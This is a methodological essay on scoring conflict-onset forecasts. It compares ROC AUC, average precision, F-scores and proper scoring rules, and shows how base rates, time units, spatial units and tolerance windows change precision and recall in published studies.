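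They ran no simulations and instead cite those in a 2015 study of tests for rare diseases. They are wrong that a model which never predicts war would do well on the ROC criterion. It would have high accuracy, but it gives every case the same score, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. They also misread an area of 0.07 under the precision-recall curve as meaning that the model predicts about 7% of the conflicts that occur. That percentage would be recall, whereas the area is the average precision over all levels of recall. Their central point is still correct, since a ROC AUC of 0.90 does give a misleading impression of how often warnings would be right.

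### The case against it

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of one event. Let f be the false positive rate there and w the share of all cases that get a warning, which they call the firing rate. Then average over all events:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of f

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f / w

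In the second line, the product (1 − π)f is the number of false alarms as a share of all cases. Dividing it by w, the share of cases that receive a warning, gives the share of warnings that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Apart from the effect of the fixed base rate, the models' scores differ only because of the division by w. At the top of the ranking w is tiny, so a false alarm there lowers precision far more than one lower down.

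Among the ten countries, A ranked first but had no event, while B ranked second and had one. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.167, whereas swapping F and G, the other neighbouring pair in the wrong order, raises it by only 0.024. Either swap raises ROC AUC by 0.048. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any such pair improves ROC AUC equally, and improves average precision more the higher the pair ranks. They conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter to the user rather than on how rare the events are.

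Their third theorem covers data that mix two groups with different base rates. If the scores are calibrated in the group with the lower base rate, and that rate is low enough, the correction that raises average precision most will almost certainly be in the group with the higher base rate. In simulations, they gave one group a base rate of 5% and the other 1%, then improved the ranking step by step to raise either average precision or ROC AUC. Raising average precision mostly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking of the 1% group worse. Raising ROC AUC helped both groups. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew as the difference in base rates increased.

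The gap is much wider than that in conflict data. In Mueller and Rauh's data, the monthly risk is about 40% where fighting has just stopped and 0.2% in the hard cases. A team that picks its model by average precision over all countries will probably get the one that best ranks countries with recent violence, even if it wants early warning of new wars. Scoring the hard cases separately avoids this.

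McDermott and colleagues also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Richardson and colleagues trace the recommendation to a remark by Davis and Goadrich that ROC curves can look too optimistic when events are rare. That remark was about how the curves look, and Davis and Goadrich did not argue that the area under the precision-recall curve is better than the area under the ROC curve for choosing between models. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, still makes the recommendation and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

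### Which mistakes a conflict forecaster should care about

Both sides are right about the mathematics. Users of the warnings want to know how many will be correct at a given base rate, and Saito and Rehmsmeier show that ROC AUC does not measure this. Richardson and colleagues show that ROC AUC measures ranking skill separately from the base rate, which researchers need when comparing results across datasets. McDermott and colleagues address the choice between two models on the same data, which neither argument settles.

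For that choice they recommend ROC AUC when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in cancer screening. The recommendation is weaker for conflict warning, even though it seems to fit that description. In the bell-curve model with a ROC AUC of 0.90, about 70% of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the fifth of onsets with the lowest risk scores. To catch any of those, a forecaster would have to issue warnings in about a sixth of all quiet country-years. At a base rate of 2%, that makes sense only if a missed onset is more than about 44 times as bad as a false alarm. Most of the shortfall would therefore never affect a user who puts that ratio lower.

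Average precision has the opposite bias. In the same model, the highest-scoring fifth of onsets contributes almost half of the total. The bias also gets stronger as events get rarer, which McDermott and colleagues understate in their conclusion. The weight 1/w is 12 times larger at 10% recall than at 90% recall when half of the cases are events, and about 100 times larger when 2% are. Rarity makes the choice of score matter more, but it is not a reason to prefer average precision.

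Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to measure the area under only the left part of the ROC curve, up to a false positive rate of 10%. This partial area separates Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers correctly and does not change with the base rate. But the 10% limit is too high for rare events. At a base rate of 0.2%, even a model that caught every onset with a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of only 2%. Researchers therefore have to consider the base rate when choosing a lower limit.

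Reporting both scores takes little extra work. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a medical study, reports ROC AUC to show how well the model ranks patients and average precision to show how concentrated the true cases are among the patients ranked highest. If the two scores rank two models differently, the models' curves cross, and a plot will show where.

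### F-scores and the threshold they imply

An F-score combines precision and recall at a single threshold. The most common version, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. The model with 15% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.23. A forecaster who warns about every country-year, with 2% precision and 100% recall, has an F1 of 0.04, although the ordinary average is 0.51.

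The F-beta family adds a weight, β:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 favour recall and values below 1 favour precision. In terms of counts, a miss weighs β² times as much as a false alarm, so one missed onset counts as much as four false alarms in F2. For the example model, F2 is 0.34 and F0.5 is 0.17.

Forecasts with the same F1 score can be very different. Boyd and colleagues mark three points with an F1 of 0.45 on a plot for a base rate of 33%. One is impossible, one is barely better than guessing, and one has good precision at modest recall. Warning of conflict in every case would score 0.50, more than any of them.

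Many researchers pick the threshold with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated forecasts this threshold is half of the best attainable F1. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of warnings plus the number of events. One more warning, on a case with risk s, therefore adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2s to the numerator, 2TP. F1 goes up only if 2s is greater than the current F1, so adding warnings in order of risk raises F1 until the risk falls to half of F1.

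Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%, and for rare events it is much lower. These are the results for the bell-curve model with a ROC AUC of 0.90.

| Base rate | Best F1 | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.34 | 17% | 35% | 34% |
| 0.2% | 0.13 | 7% | 14% | 13% |

At the lower base rate, a forecaster who maximizes F1 warns about a country that has a 93% chance of staying at peace. That may be sensible, but the forecaster does so only because the model is weak. A country with a stated risk of 10% gets a warning in the second row and none in the first, even though the danger to its people is the same. Warning at 17% implies that a missed onset is about five times as bad as a false alarm, and warning at 7% implies that it is about 14 times as bad. These ratios result from maximizing F1, and nobody chose them. If the model improves, the best F1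 rises and the threshold rises with it, which implies that a missed onset is less bad relative to a false alarm than before.

Lipton and colleagues show that if a model has no information and gives every country the base rate as its probability, F1 is highest when every country gets a warning. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) rederives by calculus the rule that the best threshold for F1 is half the maximum F1. It also shows that maximising precision times recall, without correcting for chance, gives a similar rule, with the threshold at half the precision.

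*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures for use in medicine against two desirable characteristics and finds that only F1 has neither. The paper recommends reporting ROC AUC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks for each outcome, and a measure of the benefit of the resulting decisions.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

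Forecasts published as probabilities can be scored without a threshold. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an event and 0 for none), averaged over all cases. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the risk they believe. If a forecaster believes the risk is q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. F1, ROC AUC and average precision lack this property. The last two depend only on the order of the cases, so a forecaster could halve every risk without changing either score.

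Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, connect these scores to the decisions of a user who acts whenever the stated risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold reflects how bad a missed event is relative to a false alarm. The Brier score equals the user's average loss from both kinds of error, averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score is a similar average with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other. That weighting matters for conflict forecasts. If a war breaks out after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores for that case are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who stated a risk of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

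The Brier score averages evenly over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, such as investigating a country only once its risk reaches 90%. Medical statisticians have criticised it for this, and Flores and colleagues respond with versions that average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. They recommend the Brier or logarithmic score when each decision stands alone. For a user who can act on only a fixed number of cases, such as a ministry with staff to study ten countries, they consider the areas under the curves appropriate, because the order of the cases is what matters. Few researchers follow this advice so far. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

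Some conflict forecasters now give a probability for every possible number of deaths instead of predicting whether a conflict will occur. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to such forecasts. It takes the Brier score for the question "will there be at most x deaths?" and adds up these scores over all x. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

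### When nearly every case is an easy zero

Proper scoring rules average over all cases. When events are rare, almost all cases are places without conflict that any forecaster gets right, so good and bad forecasts get nearly identical scores. The table gives Brier scores for calibrated bell-curve models.

| Forecast | Brier score at 2% base rate | Brier score at 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every case | 0.0196 | 0.00200 |
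| Model with ROC AUC 0.90 | 0.0163 | 0.00193 |

At a 2% base rate, the model's Brier score is 17% better than the constant forecast's. At 0.2%, it is less than 4% better, although the model ranks cases equally well. Raising the ROC AUC to 0.95 at the lower base rate would triple precision at 50% recall, from 3% to 9%, but the Brier score would fall only from 0.00193 to 0.00177, a difference readers could easily overlook in a results table.

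Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, estimated a full distribution of conflict deaths for each month in 13,110 grid squares in Africa and the Middle East, and submitted these forecasts to the VIEWS prediction challenge. Fewer than 0.4% of the squares have any deaths in an average month. The models beat almost all the simple benchmarks built from conflict history, but by tiny margins. To interpret those margins, the researchers scored simulated forecasts with varying amounts of error and noise, and concluded that the small differences in score probably reflect sizable differences in forecast quality.

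They also compared average ranks across countries. Their models were at a disadvantage against the benchmarks when the comparison included countries without violence, but had a clear lead when it covered only country-years with some violence. That restriction removes many of the easy zeros, but it selects cases by their outcome, which makes a proper scoring rule improper. A forecaster can then gain by exaggerating the risk everywhere, because false alarms in peaceful countries are no longer penalized. Selecting cases by something known in advance, such as years since the last conflict, removes easy zeros without rewarding exaggeration.

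## Why shorter time units lower both numbers

Shorter time units add many periods without an onset that are easy to predict. A country with one onset in ten years has nine years without an onset in a yearly dataset, and 119 months without one in a monthly dataset. A forecaster who switches from years to months can expect both precision and recall to fall. Beger and colleagues scored the same model of irregular leadership changes by year and by month on data from 2012 to 2014. The model predicted half of the events with a precision of 44% by year, and a quarter of them with a precision of 7% by month.

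### The example in months

The model in the running example warned about 100 of 1,500 country-years and caught 15 of 30 onsets. The same period contains 18,000 country-months but still only 30 onsets, so the base rate falls from 2% to 0.17%. Suppose the model can pick out risky years but gives all twelve months of a year the same score. Each yearly warning then becomes twelve monthly warnings, at most one of which can be a hit, so the model issues 1,200 warnings and has 15 hits. Recall is still 50%, but precision falls from 15% to 1.25%.

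A ministry that can follow up only 100 warnings has to drop the other 1,100. Because the scores within a year are all equal, it has to choose at random, and the 100 it keeps contain 1.25 hits on average. Recall falls to about 4%, while precision stays at 1.25% instead of rising as it usually does when warnings are cut.

Only better timing would help. The models in the next table all flag the same 100 country-years, but some can narrow the danger to part of the year. In the 15 country-years with an onset, that part always includes the month of the onset.

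| Shortest period the model can pick out | Precision | Recall if it warns throughout that period | Recall with only 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.25% | 50% | 4% |
| Half-year | 2.5% | 50% | 8% |
| Quarter | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| Month | 15% | 50% | 50% |

Scored by year, the four models are identical. Scored by month, they differ by a factor of twelve, and the whole difference is timing.

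In the monthly data, the least precise model has a precision of 1.25%, so its user has to watch 80 country-months for each onset caught. That is the same as the 6.7 country-years a user has to watch in the yearly data. Lift is also 7.5 in both cases, because the monthly precision and base rate are both a twelfth of their yearly values. The model is as good as it was in the yearly data, so comparing its monthly precision with another model's yearly precision is misleading.

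### More quiet units for the same onsets

Dividing years into months changes several things, which affect precision and recall differently. The simplest change is that there are more non-events for every event. With recall held at 50% and the false positive rate at 5.8%, lowering the base rate from 2% to 1 in 600 cuts precision from 15% to 1.4%. Precision falls further, to 1.25%, because each of the 15 years that the model flagged correctly contains eleven months without an onset. These months add 165 false alarms and raise the false positive rate to 6.6%.

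Extra non-events alone lower precision and leave recall unchanged, since there are still 30 onsets. Recall falls only if something else happens as well.

Recall is often lower with shorter time units because the forecaster has raised the threshold. Beger and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1, separately for monthly and yearly data. Choosing it this way lowers recall when events get rarer, even if the model ranks cases equally well. Some of the lower monthly recall in published results therefore comes from how researchers picked the threshold.

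### A warning one month early

Suppose a forecaster warns about a country for March and the war starts in April. In monthly data this is a false alarm in March and a miss in April, so one small error in timing lowers both precision and recall. In yearly data the same forecast is a hit. The same problem can occur in yearly data when a warning for one year precedes a war that starts the next January, but yearly data have one boundary a year instead of twelve.

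Suppose the model issues a warning for one month in each of the 100 years it flagged. Among the 15 years with an onset, the warning is for the right month in 3, one month off in 5, two or three months off in 4, and further off in 3. Measured by month instead of by year, the model's precision falls from 15% to 3% and its recall from 50% to 10%.

Çiflikli and Metternich (2019) argue in *We predict conflict better than we thought!* that the usual yes-or-no measures tend to understate the skill of models on data that track the same countries over time. They propose measures based on temporal residuals, which account for how far off in time a forecast was. They test these measures on existing studies and in Monte Carlo experiments, which repeatedly generate artificial data where the true answer is known. They conclude that conflict models have predicted much better than researchers had thought.

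How far that holds for a given model depends on whether its false alarms cluster around events. Beger and colleagues found that 38 of 77 false alarms at their higher threshold fell within six months of an irregular leadership change, but only 75 of 2,199 (3.4%) did at their lower threshold. If the six months include time both before and after the event, up to 2.2% of all country-months lie that close to one, so 3.4% is only slightly more than chance would produce. A measure that allows for errors in timing will therefore do little to improve the scores of a model whose threshold is set low to catch as many events as possible.

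### Predictors that barely move within a year

A model can time an onset only if something in its data changes beforehand. In *The right kind of variance*, a post on the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, Beger compares Denmark, with an income of $38,000 per person, and Mauritania, with $2,000 and a president who took power in a coup. Models built on income, regime type and ethnic diversity give Mauritania a higher risk of civil war, as expected. But they are poor at predicting the year in which a war there would start, and worse over shorter periods.

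Beger's explanation is that most of the variance in these predictors comes from differences between countries' averages rather than changes over time within each country. For income, almost all of the variance is between countries. The standard deviation between countries is about $15,400 per person, while a typical country's income changes by 2% in a year, give or take 6 percentage points. The share of a country covered by mountains, a predictor in the civil war models of the early 2000s, is the extreme case because it never changes.

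A model with only such predictors has to give a country nearly the same risk in every month of the year. A yearly risk of 12%, spread evenly, is 1.06% in each month. No threshold can separate one of those months from another, as in the first row of the table above. Eelco van der Maat, a researcher at Leiden University, writes that scholars understand where civil conflict occurs but not quite when.

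Beger recommends event data, which are counts of protests, threats, arrests and clashes taken from news reports. Roughly half the variance in these counts is between countries and half is within countries over time. Counts of protests in neighbouring countries vary almost entirely over time. Beger notes that variation is necessary but not sufficient, since random noise also varies a great deal and predicts nothing.

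The forecasts for irregular leadership changes combine seven models. Each has one equation for whether a country is at risk, based on slow-moving variables, and another for when the event will happen, based mostly on event data. In one model, the at-risk estimate for Thailand stays at its maximum for the whole period, so all the change in its forecast comes from the timing equation. In Ukraine, the forecast risk rose tenfold between November 2013 and the fall of President Yanukovych in February 2014. The forecasts do contain information about timing, but their monthly precision in the test data was still only 7%.

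Other researchers have had less success with event data. *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, tested whether machine-coded monthly event counts improve forecasts of conflict between pairs of states. Contrary to expectation, they added little to structural predictors. The study covered wars between states, which are much rarer than civil wars, and trained its models on artificially balanced data, so it is only indirect evidence about civil war onset. It does show that data can change from month to month without improving forecasts much.

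### More rows but no more onsets to learn from

Shorter time units give a researcher many more rows of data. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy (2012), in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, chose half-months partly for this reason, because four years of data then yield 96 observations per country. But nearly all the additional rows contain no onset, since the number of onsets stays the same. The model also has the harder task of learning from those onsets what distinguishes the month of an onset from the months just before it.

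Tikuisis and colleagues studied 25 countries, each over two separate two-year periods. Trained coders rated 26,277 news events from 1 to 3 on how directly each related to the state's stability, how many of the country's political groups it affected, and how far it went beyond recent events. A destabilizing event with the top rating on all three scored −9, and a half-month containing one counted as a crisis. The researchers dropped half-months that directly followed another crisis, so the model got no credit for forecasting that trouble would continue.

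They first fitted a model to 21 of the countries, with 38 crises in 1,711 half-months. It issued two warnings, one of them correct, so precision was 50% and recall 2.6%. Accuracy was 97.8%, the same as for a forecaster who never warned. For the four remaining countries, the model issued no warnings and missed all nine crises. As Beger's argument would suggest, two yearly indices of state fragility did not help to predict crises in any of the tests.

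The researchers then fitted a separate model to each of four countries, using the first three years of data and testing on the fourth.

| Country | Crises in fitted data | Hits / warnings | Crises in test year | Hits / warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau | 3 | 1 / 2 | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Sri Lanka | 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Sudan | 3 | 2 / 11 | 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Yemen | 8 | 4 / 6 | 1 | 0 / 7 |

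Across the test years, the models issued nine false warnings and missed all six crises. Tikuisis and colleagues conclude that precision and recall were too low and inconsistent for practical use, although accuracy usually exceeded 90%.

Nine warnings placed at random would have produced less than half a hit on average, so the test years alone can't show whether the models were worse than guessing. The way the researchers built the models gives more reason to doubt them. They screened 80 candidate measures and kept those that differed significantly before a crisis, in the expected direction. About two would pass that screen by chance even if none of them mattered, and the single-country models ended up with one or two measures each. With three to eight crises to learn from, a model can easily fit coincidences.

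Short units also left less data for each predictor. The coders sampled about 22 events per country per month, or about 11 per half-month. The researchers then sorted these by type, which left only a handful of events in each average and made the averages noisy. Tikuisis and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with longer units, so their study can't show how much of the failure came from using half-months and how much from the data or the definition of a crisis.

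Beger and colleagues also had few events to learn from, only 25 for all seven of their component models.

### Why ROC AUC can stay the same

Some models rank cases about equally well by month and by year, which seems to contradict a large fall in precision. Beger and colleagues report results for two periods, one used to set the combined model's weights and one used to test it.

| | ROC AUC by month | ROC AUC by year | Precision by month | Precision by year |
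|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, weighting period | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.7% | 100% |
| Combined model, test period | 0.839 | 0.959 | 7.4% | 44% |
| "Leader characteristics" model, test period | 0.776 | 0.750 | 4.7% | 44% |

In the first row, the ROC AUC is nearly the same by month as by year. In the third row, it is slightly higher by month, but precision is about a tenth of its yearly value.

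In the example, a model with a yearly ROC AUC of 0.90 gives every month the score of its year. Computing the monthly ROC AUC means comparing each onset month with the 17,970 months without an onset. Of these, 17,640 belong to years without an onset, so the comparisons come out as they did in the yearly data. The other 330 are quiet months in onset years, where the comparisons come out even on average. The monthly ROC AUC is therefore 0.893. Switching from years to months increases the number of false alarms and the number of quiet periods by about the same factor, so ROC AUC hardly changes. The number of hits stays the same, however, so precision at 50% recall falls from 23% to 1.9%.

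So a stable ROC AUC does not show that a model can time events. A model with no timing skill gets 0.893, because nearly all the comparisons are between different years or different countries. To test timing, a researcher has to compare an onset month with other months in the same country.

The leadership-change results don't all follow this pattern. In the test period, seven of the eight models, including the combined one, had a higher ROC AUC by year, with differences of 0.09 to 0.23. With eight events, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the ROC AUC by 0.125, so differences of this size may be largely due to luck. The yearly precision figures are also fragile because they are based on few warnings. The 100% in the table is three correct warnings out of three, and each 44% is four out of nine.

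### Unit length, outcome window and forecast horizon

Moving from years to months usually changes both the unit of analysis and the outcome window. The unit sets how often the forecaster issues a forecast. The window is the length of time within which the event must happen for the forecast to come true. The forecast horizon, or how far ahead the window lies, can change independently of both.

Conflictforecast.org uses monthly units but forecasts over windows of 3 and 12 months, whereas VIEWS always uses a one-month window and varies only how far ahead it forecasts.

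Shorter time units lower the base rate only if the forecast window shrinks too. If a forecaster issues a new forecast every month for the following twelve months, every onset falls inside the windows of twelve successive forecasts. The 30 onsets in the example then produce about 360 positive country-months out of 18,000, and the base rate is again 2%.

With overlapping windows, recall counts country-months instead of onsets, so a model whose alarms start six months before every war has a recall of only 50%, although it missed none of them. The 360 positives also come from only 30 independent events. If the researcher splits the country-months at random into training and test data, the same onset will appear in both and inflate the test score.

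Forecasting further ahead lowers precision and recall when the predictors go out of date, but it doesn't make events rarer. Last month's protests are little help in predicting an onset in a particular month three years away, whereas income and regime type will probably be much the same by then. Slow-moving variables like these can't predict when an onset will occur, but they lose the least predictive value as the horizon grows.

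Confusing window and horizon can also flatter a model. To get yearly forecasts, Beger and colleagues combined their monthly risks p with the formula:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₂)

This is the probability that the event happens in at least one of the months. Each monthly risk uses predictors from the month before, so the yearly figure for Egypt in 2013 includes risks calculated after the army had removed President Morsi in July. That figure could not have been calculated in January. Because the horizon is still one month, the yearly precision of 44% is probably higher than a true year-ahead forecast would have achieved. But for their forecast of April to September 2014, they used data only up to March and combined risks from one to six months ahead. Ukraine had the highest risk, 28% over the six months, equivalent to a steady 5.3% per month.

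### The same effect on a map

Dividing a country into squares has the same effect as dividing a year into months. A country of about 300,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Italy, covers about 100 squares of 55 by 55 kilometres. If all 150 countries in the example were that size, the data would contain 1.8 million square-months, and 30 onsets, each beginning in one square, would give a base rate of 1 in 60,000. A model that identified the right country and year but neither the square nor the month would need 120,000 warnings to get its 15 hits, a precision of 0.0125%.

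Near misses also occur in space. If a model warns of an attack in one square and the attack happens in a neighboring square, the result counts as both a false alarm and a miss, though a peacekeeping commander would probably still find the warning useful. Slow-moving predictors such as roads, terrain and land cover are more useful for predicting location than timing. They differ between squares, which helps predict where in a country fighting is likely, but as Beger points out, they don't change over time, so they can't predict when.

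Most squares never have an onset, so a model has to pool data across squares instead of learning from each one separately. Mittermaier and colleagues tested models for separate regions, which need less data and can allow for differences between conflicts. Actual violence is less sparse than the example suggests, because an ongoing war usually covers several neighbouring squares.

### Wider windows and tolerance for near misses

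Researchers can raise both precision and recall by widening the forecast window, or by keeping monthly forecasts and counting warnings as correct when their timing is slightly off. Readers tend to overlook that both changes also make a random warning more likely to be right. The table uses the model that issued one monthly warning in each of 100 flagged years.

| A warning counts as correct if the onset comes | Hits | Precision | Recall | Precision of random warnings | Lift |
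|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same month | 3 | 3% | 10% | 0.17% | 18 |
| Within one month either side | 8 | 8% | 27% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Within three months either side | 12 | 12% | 40% | 1.2% | 10 |
| In the same calendar year | 15 | 15% | 50% | 2% | 7.5 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but precision rises fivefold from the first row to the last, while lift falls by more than half.

Precision also rose in the leadership-change data when Beger and colleagues counted warnings within six months of an event as correct. At the higher threshold, it went from 4.9% to 52%. Random warnings would have had a precision of up to 2.2% under that rule, again assuming that the six months run both ways, instead of 0.17%. Lift fell from 29 to about 23, so most of the tenfold improvement came from the easier rule. At the lower threshold, precision rose from 1.0% to 4.4% and lift fell from 5.8 to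 about 2. Beger and colleagues also pair the precision of about 50% with a recall of about 25%, but that recall comes from the test period alone. The 52% covers the full period, over which recall at the higher threshold was 9%.

A tolerance rule can reward forecasters for repeating warnings. If a forecaster warns in each of the six months before an onset and in the month itself, a six-month tolerance counts seven correct warnings for a single war, which raises precision. Counting each onset as one hit, however many warnings came before it, removes that incentive. Warnings issued after the onset should not count as correct, since they can't help anyone prepare. Beger and colleagues' wording for irregular leadership changes (ILCs), "within 6 months of an observed ILC", could include them. Engineers who look for faults in power grids and chemical plants face the same problem when scoring alarms.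 *Formally Exploring* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in such data, finds that current measures are often misleading and proposes formal properties that a sound measure should have.

Even a fair tolerance rule discards information about timing, and how much that matters depends on the user. Tikuisis and colleagues wanted warnings two to four weeks ahead for preventive diplomacy and security planning. They considered forecasts two years ahead useful for longer-term plans but inadequate for responding to a crisis. A warning that gets only the year right is of little use to an embassy deciding when to evacuate its staff, but it is almost as useful as a more precise one to an aid agency drawing up its annual budget.

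Forecasters can serve users who need different windows by publishing monthly risks. The formula above combines monthly risks issued on the same date into a six-month or yearly risk, but a yearly risk can't be divided into months without further information. If forecasters also score the monthly risks over several windows and report the precision of random warnings for each, users can look up the window that fits their decision.

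## Tests on past data

Researchers evaluate conflict models by testing them on past years. In an out-of-sample test, they fit the model to one part of the data and score its forecasts on another part, usually a later one. Some papers report counts of hits and false alarms, while others give only one point on the ROC curve or the area under it (ROC AUC). The precision formula converts a single point into precision at any base rate. When a paper gives only a ROC AUC, the equal-width bell curves from the earlier sections give a rough estimate of precision at 50% recall.

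### From significance to forecasting

Most early statistical work on civil war looked for causes, and researchers judged a variable by whether its effect was statistically significant. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* that this work had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on when and where conflict would begin.

A statistically significant variable can be almost useless for forecasting. Suppose 3,000 country-years have a risk factor and 3,000 do not, and conflict begins in 2% of the first group and 1% of the second. A difference of 60 onsets to 30 would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.001). But a forecaster who warns about every country-year with the risk factor has a precision of only 2% and a lift of 1.3.

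The main aim of *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, was to forecast which countries would become unstable two years later. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Instability included civil war, genocide, and the collapse of a democracy or of central government. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9%. Nearly a third of these episodes were regime changes without a civil war.

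The researchers had usable data for 117 onsets and matched each with three stable country-years from the same region and year. They set the threshold so that the model misclassified onsets and stable cases at the same rate. The model used only four variables and classified more than 80% of the cases correctly.

That means a recall of about 80% and a false positive rate of about 20%. In the matched sample, where one case in four is an onset, precision is 57%. At the real base rate of 1.9%, it is 7%. In an average year with about 150 countries, a user would have received about 32 warnings, two or three of them correct.

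The real false positive rate could be higher or lower than 20%. The stable cases had to be free of instability from two years before the observation to four years after it, which leaves out many countries that are hard to classify, but matching by region leaves out most of the easy ones, such as stable countries in western Europe. Goldstone and colleagues also used accuracy on these samples to choose among models, so part of the 80% comes from picking a model that fit these samples well.

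Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, report a similar result from an out-of-sample test. Their model used the topics of nearly 700,000 news articles to forecast civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths one year ahead. Its recall was almost 90% at a false positive rate of 20%. Civil wars begin in about 2% of country-years, so its precision was about 8%, or one correct warning in 12. The model also used data on which countries already had a smaller armed conflict, with at least 25 deaths. Some of its correct warnings were therefore probably for small wars that grew, which are easier to forecast than wars in peaceful countries.

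At these base rates, a false positive rate of 20% means that more than nine warnings in ten are wrong. Readers can easily misread it as one warning in five, and both papers describe it that way in their text, although their calculations use the correct definition.

### Good scores and four missed wars

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) is a forecasting programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency started in 2007. One of its original research teams reported two sets of results in a 2013 post on the Predictive Heuristics blog, *Prediction versus Explanation?*

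The first test used a model of civil war onset, fitted to data up to 1999, to forecast each year from 2000 to 2009, a period with 40 onsets. At a threshold of 50%, the model issued two warnings and both were right, so precision was 100% and recall was 5%. At a threshold of 10%, it caught 15 onsets and raised 245 false alarms, for a precision of 5.8% and a recall of 38%. At the lowest threshold it caught 24 of the 40, and false alarms generally outnumbered hits by about ten to one. If the data covered about 160 countries, the base rate was 2.5% and the lift at the 10% threshold was 2.3.

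The second set looks far better. The team added event data and reported that at a threshold of 50% the new models caught 199 of 286 onsets with 33 false alarms in the other 1,781 cases, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 70%.

These figures can't describe forecasts of new wars, because only four civil wars began in the out-of-sample period. The 286 cases must come at least partly from the data used to fit the models, or include months of wars already under way. The second explanation is likely because the base rate is 14%, while onsets occur in only 3.8% of country-months even under Mueller and Rauh's very loose definition.

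The four new wars were in Senegal, Nigeria, Syria and Libya. In the month before Senegal's war began, the models put its risk at about one in four. They put Syria's at one in ten and the other two lower, so the 50% threshold missed all four. In *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, the article behind the post, Ward et al. (2013) call the model about as accurate in forecasting as in reproducing the previous ten years. A score over all country-months can support that claim even if the model misses every new war, because four onsets among thousands of country-months barely affect the score.

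### Mueller and Rauh's test and the conflict trap

Mueller and Rauh's test of the largest onset model of its time shows how much of a good score comes from countries with recent violence. The researchers collected more than four million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two news services, BBC Monitoring and LatinNews. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, sorted the text into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and elections. For each country and month, the researchers calculated each topic's share of coverage and a running total that gives older months less weight.

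They compared three models. The "text" model used the topics and the amount of coverage. The "history" model used only the number of months since the last conflict death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. The third model used both sets of predictors.

Mueller and Rauh tested the model by forecasting each month using only data from earlier months. They trained it on everything up to January 2005 and forecast February, then added February's news and deaths, retrained, and forecast March, and continued in this way until August 2020. They also re-estimated the topics each month, because topics fitted to the whole archive would contain information from later months. They kept the settings that control the model's complexity fixed at values chosen on data from before the test.

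The table gives the ROC AUC of each model with its 95% confidence interval. The hard cases are countries with no conflict deaths for at least ten years.

| Model | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| History | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| Text and history | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |

Across all cases, a model using only three measures of past violence forecasts as well as one that also uses four million news articles. In the hard cases, where a country has long been at peace, past violence predicts no better than guessing, and all the skill comes from the news. A model can therefore do well overall and still be unable to warn of war in such a country.

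The reason is the conflict trap, in which countries that have had a war tend to have another. *The Currents of Conflict* reviews the explanations. After a war, weapons stay in circulation and former fighters struggle to return to civilian life. Investors stay away, which keeps people poor and leaves them with less to lose by joining a rebellion. Mueller and Rauh's definition of conflict, at least one death in a month, adds to the effect because a war that pauses for a month and resumes counts as a new onset.

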